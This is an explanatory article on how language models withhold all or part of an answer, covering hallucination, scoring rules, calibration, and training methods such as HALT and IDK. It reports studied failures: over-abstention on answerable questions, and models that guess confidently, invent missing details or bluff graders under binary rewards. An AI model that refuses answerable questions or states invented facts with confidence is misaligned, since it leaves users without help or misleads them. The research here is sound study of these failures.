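# Selective Abstention and Partial Answers in Language Models

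## What does it mean to withhold part of an answer?

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on what it learned from a large body of writing. When a question is about something that writing barely covered, the model usually still gives a fluent answer, and part of it may be false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because its answer would probably be wrong or unsupported.

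A model can abstain from a whole question or from part of it. If it replies "I don't know" to a request for a biography, it abstains in full. If it gives the person's profession and country but leaves out a doubtful date of birth, it abstains in part, and the reply is a partial answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. It gives each question and response a score from 0, where the system returns the answer, to 1, where it declines outright, and counts everything in between as partial abstention. That includes hedged replies and even self-contradictory ones, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Such a reply withholds nothing, so it makes sense to distinguish it from a partial answer, which gives the parts the model can support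 and withholds the rest.

The parts of an answer are usually divided into claims. A claim is a short statement of one fact that a reader can check on its own; *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls it an atomic fact. One sentence often holds several claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which states a nationality, a profession and a date. A model might be sure of the year but unsure of the day. Mathematics and code need a different unit, the step, which is one line whose correctness depends on the lines before it. A span is any stretch of text, and may hold one claim, several, or part of one.

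### The forms a partial answer takes

The simplest way to withhold part of an answer is to leave it out silently. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a training method that teaches a model to write biographies without the claims it would have got wrong. The reader sees a shorter biography with no sign that anything is missing. Deletion works badly for a proof or a program, because later lines may depend on the missing one, so there the method replaces the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". With this phrase, the model both gives notice that it is withholding something and stops early. A model can also give notice in the middle of a biography ("I am not certain of her birth date") and continue, or stop early without saying so.

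A hedge states a claim but adds doubt, as in "she may have studied in Paris". Evaluators must decide whether a hedged claim counts as given or withheld, and the choice can significantly affect the score. One variant of HALT keeps doubtful steps and labels them "Uncertain". Its evaluation excludes these steps when measuring how much of the answer is correct, but counts them when measuring how complete the answer is. This is generous because the response gets credit for including the doubtful steps without being penalised for errors in them.

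The last way to withhold part of an answer is to make a less specific statement. Goren and colleagues have the model produce increasingly vague versions of a doubtful claim, ending with no answer at all, and keep the most specific version in which the model's confidence is high enough. "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" or "born in 1897". As a cautionary example, they cite the launch of Google's Bard chatbot in February 2023, when a demonstration answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier. Without the words "very first", the statement would have been true and still useful.

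### Three reasons to withhold

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates each group with a pair of requests that differ only in the detail that should trigger abstention.

One pair of questions illustrates missing knowledge: who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. Another illustrates ambiguity: when *Casino Royale* came out, and when the 2006 *Casino Royale* came out. More than one film has that title, so a model cannot tell from the title alone which one the user means, however much it knows about cinema. Supplied material can also be insufficient, when a document lacks the relevant passage or two documents disagree. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and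 colleagues, 2025) collects questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information.

These two grounds are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Nobody could name the author of *Starlight Reverie*, so the question could also be classed as one with a false premise. Work on simpler classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, has long made a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) ties ambiguity to inputs for which the right label is itself unclear, and novelty to inputs unlike nearly everything in the training data.

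A model may also withhold part of an answer because a policy forbids it. Suppose a user asks for a tutorial on planning a week's meals and another on picking the lock of a front door. The model may well have the lock-picking instructions right, so its probability of being correct has no bearing on the refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusals due to uncertainty and refusals due to policy look alike. A simple count of refusals can therefore mix the two. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first record whether a reply to a harmful request complied fully, partly or not at all. They go by what the reply delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task. They then sort the refusals by the justification offered: a lack of capacity, a rule imposed on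 the system, or the wrongness of the act. Uncertain answers should also be judged by what they deliver, since a biography that opens with "I can't be sure about this" and then states every doubtful claim has withheld nothing.

### Correctness, completeness, coverage and calibration

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of an obscure artist that includes four facts about her. The model can offer four claims, each with a probability of being right: she was a sculptor (0.95), was born in Portugal (0.9), studied in Paris (0.7) and won a national prize in 1962 (0.4).

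Correctness, or precision, is the number of right claims divided by the number given, while completeness, or recall, is the number of right claims divided by the number wanted. Coverage is the share of claims that the model gives instead of withholding. When each question has a single short answer, coverage is the share of questions answered.

If the model states all four claims, it gets 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.95 of them right on average. The model gives four claims and the user wants four, so expected correctness and completeness are both 2.95/4, or about 0.74. If the model states only the profession and the birthplace, it gets 1.85 right on average, so expected correctness is 1.85/2, or about 0.93, and expected completeness is 1.85/4, or about 0.46.

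| Claims stated | Coverage | Expected correctness | Expected completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, birthplace, Paris, prize | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Profession, birthplace, Paris | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Profession, birthplace | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Profession | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

Dropping the claims about Paris and the prize removes an average of 0.9 false claims (0.3 + 0.6), but also 1.1 true ones (0.7 + 0.4). Withholding what the model would have got right is called over-abstention. Itai and colleagues measure it on whole questions, as the fraction of answerable queries on which the model abstains.

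Correctness alone is easy to inflate. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its FActScore, a measure of correctness, by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts, and the last row of the table shows how. The score also leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer entirely. A common compromise between correctness and completeness is their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* uses. Computed from the expected values for the artist, F1 is 0.74 for all four claims, 0.73 without the prize and 0.62 without the prize and Paris. F1 is therefore slightly higher when the model states the prize, even though that claim is more likely false than true.

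Completeness depends on which facts an answer is expected to include, and HALT measures it in two ways. The first counts every fact that a full reply needs, as in the table. The second counts only the facts that the model got right in its own draft before the new training, which avoids penalizing the model for leaving out facts it never had. The artist's full draft contains 2.95 correct claims on average, and the two-claim biography keeps 1.85 of them, so its completeness is about 0.63 by the second measure and 0.46 by the first, which is stricter.

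Coverage is also harder to measure when an answer includes vague statements. "Born in Europe" gives less information than "born in Portugal" but more than no answer, and a simple count of claims doesn't capture the difference. Goren and colleagues therefore weight each claim by how much it narrows down the people it could describe, and define coverage as the share of that information that remains.

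All these measures need a grader, which is a person, model or program that judges a response or its parts. The grader often works from a reference, which is a known correct answer or a source document. Min and colleagues check whether a chosen source supports a claim, a narrower question than whether the claim is true. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because statements about people's lives tend to be specific and checkable, and the people can range from famous to obscure. They weight every claim equally, so an error about a prize counts as much as an error about a profession.

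A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about seven in ten of the claims it puts at 0.7 should be true. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* that this is a stricter requirement than ranking claims in the right order. Suppose the model reported 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the claims about the artist instead of the true figures. The order would be the same, so keeping the best two claims would produce the same biography as before, but keeping only claims above 0.8 would now leave none.

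### When to answer: Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold, and the values assigned to a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine that threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) put the reasoning in terms of loss in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For each input, the system compares the expected loss from the best available answer with the fixed loss from abstaining, and chooses the option with the smaller loss.

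Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention 0.2. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, which is below 0.2 exactly when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the decision depends only on whether p is above the threshold, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If these penalties apply separately to each claim about the artist, the model should state the profession and the birthplace. With an abstention penalty of 0.5, it should also include the claim about Paris, and with a penalty of 0.7, the claim about the prize as well.

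Many users could not put a number on how bad an abstention is. They might prefer to cap the error rate and maximize coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off and abstain when it is above. Only cases exactly at the cut-off may require a random choice.

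If a step counts as right only when every earlier step is right, the probability that a step is right can never rise along the chain. Once it falls below the threshold, it stays there. This creates a single stopping point, so "Unsure from here" suits a proof better than scattered gaps.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. A language model's decisions about what to withhold can therefore be no more reliable than its confidence estimates.

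### Three kinds of training

A threshold can be applied outside the model, as when Ren and colleagues score finished answers and replace those below the threshold with "Sorry, I don't know". Training instead builds the behaviour into the model by changing its weights, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with answers to imitate. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more likely after the text before it. It does not compare the answer with alternatives or check whether the answer is true, so developers teach partial answers by editing the answers in the training data. For the artist, the edited answer would include only the profession and the birthplace. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* creates such answers from the model's own drafts, using a grader with a reference to find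 the wrong parts. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier version for whole questions, in which "I don't know" replaces the model's wrong or uncertain answers.

Preference training uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a judgement about which answer is better. For example, the two-claim biography may be preferred to the four-claim one that invents a prize. Some developers first train a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements as a score, and then adjust the language model towards high scores with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. The comparisons can favour an answer over a refusal where the model has the knowledge, and a refusal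 over an answer where it doesn't. But they don't record the reason for each preference, so training doesn't distinguish between a shorter biography that was preferred because it was true and one that was preferred because it was short.

In reinforcement learning with a grader, the model writes its own answers during training and the grader scores them. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The grader can be a short program that checks a sum against a reference, but for a biography it is more often another language model. The simplest score that allows for abstention is a ternary reward, which gives different values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Nobody has to write an ideal answer in advance, which saves a lot of work, but the grader can only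 reward behaviour that the model happens to produce, so a model that never leaves anything out can't learn to do so. And if the artist's whole biography receives a single score, that score applies to all four claims, so a false claim about a prize can make the true birthplace less likely next time.

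## Why does ordinary training teach models to guess?

Models learn to produce false statements during pretraining, the first stage of training, before anyone grades their answers. In this stage a model learns only to predict text, and text that begins "she was born on" usually continues with a date. A model that predicts such text well therefore gives dates most of the probability, even when the person's birthday was not in the training data. In that case it spreads the probability over the whole year, so a date sampled from it is almost always wrong.

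Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out how often this should happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Many birthdays seen only once therefore suggest many more that the model never saw. With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

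error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.02 together. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could predict the text better by rescaling them.

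The bound applies to facts with no pattern to learn. It holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes some statements of ignorance. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

The finished model doesn't have to make these errors, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. Later training could teach a model to withhold the dates it is unsure of. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score their models discourages this.

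### Binary grading

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p ≥ 0

and an abstention earns 0. A guess therefore never scores less than an abstention, and on average it scores more whenever p is above zero. In the terms of Chow's rule, the threshold is zero. The formal proof assumes that every question has a right answer other than an abstention and that the list of possible answers is finite. At least one answer must then have some chance of being right, and giving it beats abstaining.

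Partial answers also score lower on average than full answers that include a guess. Suppose a grader gives one point only if a biography of the artist from the previous section has all four facts right. If the claims are independent, a model that states all four has a 24% chance of earning the point. A model that leaves out the prize scores zero, even though there is a 60% chance that everything it says is true. If the grader instead gives a point for each correct fact, stating the prize adds 0.4 points on average, and leaving it out adds nothing.

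Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*. These included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other, WildBench, gave a little. The count covers the tests that got the most attention at the time, and the larger collections behind the leaderboards do contain some questions for which "I don't know" is the right answer.

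In an experiment that shows what binary grading hides, Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning a scoring rule and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
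| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, which raised its correct answers by only 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. GPT-5-mini had therefore been right to withhold most of those answers, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked it below o4-mini.

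### Stating the threshold in the prompt

An old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Kalai and colleagues propose to put the rule in the question as well. Their 2025 preprint suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). Answering then pays when

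p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 0.9 means 9. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent rule in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0.

They want the prompt to state the scoring rule because the harm from an error depends on how the model is used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. When the prompt doesn't state the penalty for errors, a model that answers more often scores higher under some penalties and one that abstains more often scores higher under others, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. Stating the penalty lets one model, in principle, do well under all of them.

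To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard against hallucination to four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered the scores of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and raised the other three models' scores as well.

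Much of this effect came from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the safeguard still raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. The safeguard also improved scores when the prompt told the models never to abstain, but in that case it worked by choosing the better of two answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A stated threshold helps only if models act on it, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models barely responded to the threshold they were given.

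### What the argument leaves unexplained

Running a benchmark after training doesn't change a model's weights. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the preprint, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but do encourage guessing. According to the *Nature* version, benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers choose data, model designs and training methods partly by the scores they produce. This is plausible, but neither version of the paper measures how much guessing it causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, co-author Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical". The later experiment with the safeguard compares scoring rules on finished models, so it shows which rule would favour a more cautious system, but not whether the rules made the models guess in the first place.

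The proof also assumes a test-taker that knows the scoring rule and maximises its expected score. A language model will behave like that only if its training leads it to. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini came from the same company, at a time when the same leaderboards mattered, yet one withheld 2.6% of its answers and the other 63.2%. Benchmark incentives alone can't explain that difference, so the details of training must matter a great deal.

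### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can teach guessing even when answers aren't scored. Suppose a writer uses an encyclopedia to write the training answer about the artist and includes the national prize. The model assigns that claim a probability of only 0.4, and training raises that probability. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to mention a prize in any biography, whether or not it has learned of one, and then it will invent prizes for other artists.

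Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in 2024 support part of this account. According to a summary by Kalai and colleagues, fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. The effect therefore depends on the amount of training as well as its content. A developer who measured only the early phase would have concluded that the new facts did no harm.

Fine-tuning can also go wrong because of what its examples leave out. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released the weights after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, recall rose for most kinds of question but dropped sharply for questions that lacked a necessary detail. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few questions of this kind.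 If so, the model had seen many examples of people solving problems but hardly any of people pointing out that a problem could not be solved.

### Training for reasoning

Developers train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, often with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. If the program gives 1 for a match with the reference and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, this binary grade directly affects how training updates the model's weights. In the TruthRL experiments, which tested a training method that uses a ternary reward, training with a binary reward instead reduced abstention to nearly zero.

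The effect was milder in Tülu 3, whose last training stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention recall mostly rose in the earlier stages, then fell in this one. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with those for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The benchmark AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to detect models that abstain too often. One unanswerable question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels on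 88% of a sample.

Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where s1.1 gave more correct answers than Qwen 2.5 32B but abstained less often when a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. In many such cases, the reasoning models made up the missing information and continued.

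Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but abstention stayed flat on one set of altered problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same pattern, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its "reasoning effort" setting.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. The judge found more signs of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final answer. The reasoning therefore contained some of the information needed for a partial answer, but the model left it out of the final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain improved recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, without much loss of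 precision. So at least part of the problem is a tendency to answer that instructions can change.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correctness made the models too ready to give definite answers. The 24% figure is weak evidence for this, because developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on other models' reasoning, without directly rewarding them for correctness. They may still have picked up the tendency from models that were trained with such rewards. The fall in Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning is more direct evidence, but it comes from one training recipe.

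The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later reasoning models may behave differently. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. But those questions have answers, so this result doesn't show that the model would detect a missing weight in a prescription. AbstentionBench also counts a caveat or a partial answer as an abstention, so its results can't show whether a model withheld the right part of an answer.

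### Raters, reward models and model judges

In preference training, a rater who can't check the facts may well prefer the biography with four claims to the one with two, because it looks more helpful. A reward model trained on such choices would give higher scores to longer and more confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the form of preference training that uses a reward model) rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The published summary of Vempala's talk also says that training after the first stage penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

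WildBench shows how a grader's instructions can create this bias. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under the instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts. A partial answer does somewhat better, but leaving out a key fact puts a reply in the same band as inventing one, so the model gains nothing by withholding the fact. These conclusions come from the instructions, and actual judges may score differently. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematical problems, which further rewards bluffing.

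Results from Tülu 3 suggest that preference training does not always discourage models from withholding answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model's abstention recall tended to improve for most kinds of question during both supervised fine-tuning and the DPO that followed. They found consistent results when comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with the released version, which had gone through several rounds of both kinds of training. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations. Preference training teaches models to give the kinds of answer preferred in the comparisons, and some developers include comparisons in which the preferred response declines to answer or corrects the question.

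Preference training can still make a model overconfident. Moon tested four open models before and after this stage on 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus its accuracy, rose in all four, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the rise came from a general increase in the probabilities. Once Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single constant, the versions from before and after preference training were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. A confidence threshold set before preference training would therefore let through too many doubtful answers afterwards.

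On short factual questions with a stated reward for abstaining, the same four models all scored better after preference training than before it, though still worse than if they had abstained every time. Their guessing did not become more harmful as their confidence rose. The four training recipes share much of their preference data, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

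## How do edited training answers teach a model to leave things out?

If training answers always include a date of birth, the model learns to give one whether or not it knows the date. So developers who want a model to leave out what it doesn't know have to find out what that model knows and edit its training answers to match.

### Early methods: the whole answer or nothing

Early methods of this kind treated each answer as a single unit. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the references. They then fine-tuned the model on the reference answers, each followed by a question asking whether the model was sure. The training text continued with "I am sure" if the model's original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The trained model still answers every question, but a developer can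 use its stated certainty to decide which answers to show.

R-Tuning raised the average precision of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 52 to 69 on exam questions in subjects covered by the training. Average precision is high when a model is more often right on the answers it is more confident about. The gains were uneven, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78 to 75 on factual questions about new topics.

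R-Tuning has two weaknesses. It trains the model to state the correct answer even to questions it got wrong, and fine-tuning on unknown facts can encourage guessing. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues replace the answer with the expression of uncertainty. R-Tuning also relies on a single attempt at each question, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model guessing at random would be labelled "sure" a quarter of the time.

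In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question to reduce the effect of luck. In their main experiments, they counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. The training answer was one of the model's own correct answers if the question was known, and otherwise a fixed refusal saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They called the result an "I don't know" (IDK) dataset.

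In a test of the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, 45% of the trivia questions counted as known by this definition. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It correctly refused 46.2%, but it also refused 19.2% that were known, which is more than two in five of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Adding DPO preference training on comparisons between answers and refusals reduced this over-abstention. Correct answers rose to 39.3%, while correct refusals fell to 38.6%.

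The labels have to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on labels made for two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B, it knew the answer but refused to give it on 27.7% and 36.4% of questions, respectively. Those datasets also contained more refusals, so the mismatch in knowledge may explain only part of the increase.

Even labels from the right model are unreliable for questions that it partly knows. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question has only a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. The training data may therefore pair one such question with an answer and another, which the model knows equally well, with a refusal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise near the boundary of what a model knows causes both excessive abstention and hallucination in models fine-tuned to abstain.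 Its method builds the training data from the model's internal beliefs instead.

A single label is also of little use for a biography that mixes known and unknown facts. For the artist from the first section, a refusal would leave out her profession and birthplace, while a full answer would include the doubtful prize.

### How HALT edits an answer

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* edits the parts of each answer separately. It starts with a pretrained model and a set of prompts with reference answers. The model drafts an answer to each prompt after seeing four other randomly chosen prompts with their answers, which demonstrate the format. The draft contains only what the model can already produce, so fine-tuning on it should not introduce new facts.

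Next, they split the draft. For biographies, they use a language model trained to extract facts, which turns complicated sentences into separate claims. For mathematics, they prompt Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, to find natural breaks. They split medical answers at full stops and code at line breaks.

Llama 3 405B then grades the parts against a reference. For a biography, it checks one claim at a time against the person's whole Wikipedia article and outputs "True" or "False". For the other three domains, it compares the numbered steps with a worked solution and finds the first wrong step. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers per domain, it misjudged between 0.27 and 1.14 parts per answer on average.

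Finally, the researchers edit the draft. In a biography, they delete the false claims and keep the true ones, or write only "Unsure from here" if none are true. In a step-by-step answer, they replace the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". They then fine-tune the pretrained model on the edited answers in the usual way.

Suppose the model's draft about the artist contains all four claims, and her article confirms everything except the prize. The training answer then gives her profession, her birthplace and her studies in Paris. The deleted claim doesn't appear in this answer, so the model can only learn to be careful about prizes from many such answers. The grader deletes about six in ten of the claims that the model has a 40% chance of getting right, which makes them much rarer in the training answers than in the drafts. It keeps nearly all the claims with a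 95% chance. If the model has some internal signal that separates the two groups, fine-tuning can teach it to state a claim only when the signal is strong.

HALT therefore depends on that signal, and the paper cites earlier evidence that language models have it. Without it, the model would learn only to write shorter answers and would drop true claims as readily as false ones.

For biographies, the wording of the prompt may also contribute. In the published examples, the prompt includes instructions to list only facts the model is certain about and to write "Unsure from here" if it can't continue. The examples also show that the training biographies are lists with one fact per line. The researchers chose not to have a model turn each list back into prose because that would have made the claims harder to grade.

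### Why a wrong step ends the answer

Deleting a wrong step doesn't work when later steps depend on it, as one of HALT's examples shows. The problem is to find what fraction of a rectangle is covered by a triangle with the same base and height. The solution finds the triangle's area (20), then the rectangle's area (40), and divides the first by the second. If the model got the rectangle's area wrong, deleting that line would leave an unexplained number in the division, and the final fraction would still be wrong.

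Errors also accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, provided that all the earlier steps are right. The chance that the first two steps are both right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For three steps it is about 0.73, and for seven it is 0.48. If the developer wants at least an 80% chance that every step shown is right, the model should stop after two, even though each step looks reliable on its own.

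Stopping early raises correctness but lowers completeness by much more. In a six-step solution, a model with this reliability gets an average of 4.2 steps right if it writes all six, so its correctness and completeness are both 0.70. If it always stops after two steps, correctness rises to about 0.86 and completeness drops to about 0.29.

These measures also give credit for steps that may be of little use on their own. A student might learn something from the first half of a proof, but a partial solution doesn't help someone who only wants the final number, and half a program usually doesn't run.

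HALT classifies an answer by its domain as either a list of independent claims or a chain of steps. It treats medical explanations as chains, so it removes everything after the first false sentence, including sentences that may not depend on it. According to the paper, some answers fit neither pattern, and later work could map which parts depend on which.

### Choosing how much to withhold

Some developers will want a more cautious model than others. To adjust the level of caution, the researchers sample five drafts for each prompt, rank them by their share of correct parts, and edit one of them. A poor draft has more errors to remove, so its edited version tends to be shorter, and a model trained on such answers learns to say less.

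The paper describes the choice of draft in two slightly different ways. In its formula, the three settings correspond to the second-worst, middle and second-best of the five drafts. In its account of the experiments, the researchers chose from the three most accurate drafts and discarded the other two, because training on those could produce a model that gave almost no correct content. In both accounts, the most cautious model learns from the least accurate of the three drafts.

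For example, the most cautious published training answer about Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, gives only the date of his death. The middle version adds an approximate birth year and says he was a Christian saint, and the least cautious version also gives his feast day in the Eastern Orthodox Church.

This is a crude way to set a threshold, because it selects whole drafts rather than individual claims. The cautious answer gives the exact day Saint Daniel died but omits that he was a saint, which the model was presumably at least as likely to get right. The claims it keeps depend partly on what one poor draft happened to contain. Over many examples, the model may still learn to be more cautious, but the setting does not correspond to a particular probability of being right. Developers also have to train a separate model for each setting, which the paper lists as a limitation.

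### What HALT achieved

The researchers trained four open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) in four domains: competition mathematics, introductory programming problems, medical questions from five specialties, and biographies of people chosen at random from Wikipedia, many of them obscure.

They compared HALT with standard fine-tuning on the reference answers and with the IDK method of Cheng and colleagues. For biographies, they also tested FactTune, which uses preference training to make answers more factual. A fourth baseline, random trimming, cut parts from the end of each training answer until the average length matched HALT's, to test whether HALT's gains come merely from saying less.

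HALT raised the correctness of what the models said by 15% on average. It raised F1, which combines correctness and completeness, by 4% relative to the baselines. Each cell in the table gives two F1 scores for Llama 3 70B. The first measures completeness against everything a full answer needs, and the second only against what the pretrained model got right in its own draft.

| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
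|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 0.71 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.38 / 0.75 |
| IDK | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.19 / 0.48 |
| HALT | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.41 / 0.83 |

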